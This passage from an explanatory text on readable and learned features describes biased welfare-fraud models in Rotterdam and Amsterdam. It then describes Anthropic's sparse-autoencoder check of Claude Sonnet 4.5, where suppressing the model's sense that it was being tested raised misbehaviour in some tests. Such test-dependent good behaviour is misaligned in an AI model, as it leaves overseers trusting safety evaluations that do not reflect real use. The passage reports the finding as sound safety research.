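The inputs were also readable in two Dutch systems that scored welfare recipients, for whom the stakes were much higher. Rotterdam used a machine learning model to choose which recipients to investigate for fraud. The investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and published *Inside the Suspicion Machine* in 2023.

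The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' opinions of the person. Critics could object to many of these from the list alone. Some inputs were worse than their names suggested. Where a caseworker could write a comment, the model received only whether there was one, so praise counted the same as criticism.

The list did not show how the model's hundreds of decision trees combined the inputs. To find out, the journalists ran the model on invented people and changed their characteristics. Scores rose for women, for parents and for people who spoke little Dutch. Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, after the city's auditors criticised it. Readable inputs had made the unfair features easy to name, yet the city had used them for several years.

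Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes, as Guo, Geiger and Braun describe in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). Its model, Smart Check, had only 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Smart Check was an Explainable Boosting Machine, the type of additive model that did well in Billa and colleagues' benchmark, so officials could inspect each input's effect separately.

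Tests still showed that the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The developers reweighted the training examples, and the difference largely disappeared. When Amsterdam tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than people without Dutch nationality, and women more often than men. The city then abandoned the project.

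An auditor who read all 15 inputs and their curves would have seen nothing about nationality or sex. The city found both biases by comparing errors between groups, a test that works equally well on a neural network. Readable features made it easier to decide what to leave out of the model, but the model was still unfair without those inputs.

### Learned features in a check before release

AI developers sometimes examine learned features before they release a model. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model released in September 2025, and described the results in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks.

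Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in Anthropic's safety tests, but its output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic was therefore worried that the good behaviour might not carry over to real use. Anthropic couldn't settle this from the transcripts alone, because a model may detect a test even when its output doesn't mention one.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare the model's features at different points in training, on scenarios from the safety tests. Some of the features that had grown most responded to fake or suspicious content. The researchers then suppressed the model's internal signals that it was in a test and ran scenarios again. The model misbehaved more often in some of these tests, though Anthropic judged that it still did about as well as earlier models or better.

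Here, learned features provided evidence that part of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Someone reading only the model's answers would have missed this. The features also helped show what to change in the next experiment. This result is more encouraging than those from AuditBench, where sparse autoencoders rarely helped, but Anthropic's researchers already had a specific suspicion and full access to the training process.

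As with any edit to a network, some of the extra misbehaviour may have had another cause. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment, because Anthropic has not published the model's weights or the autoencoders. The researchers who read X's code in January 2026 also had a description of how the system works but no way to run it.
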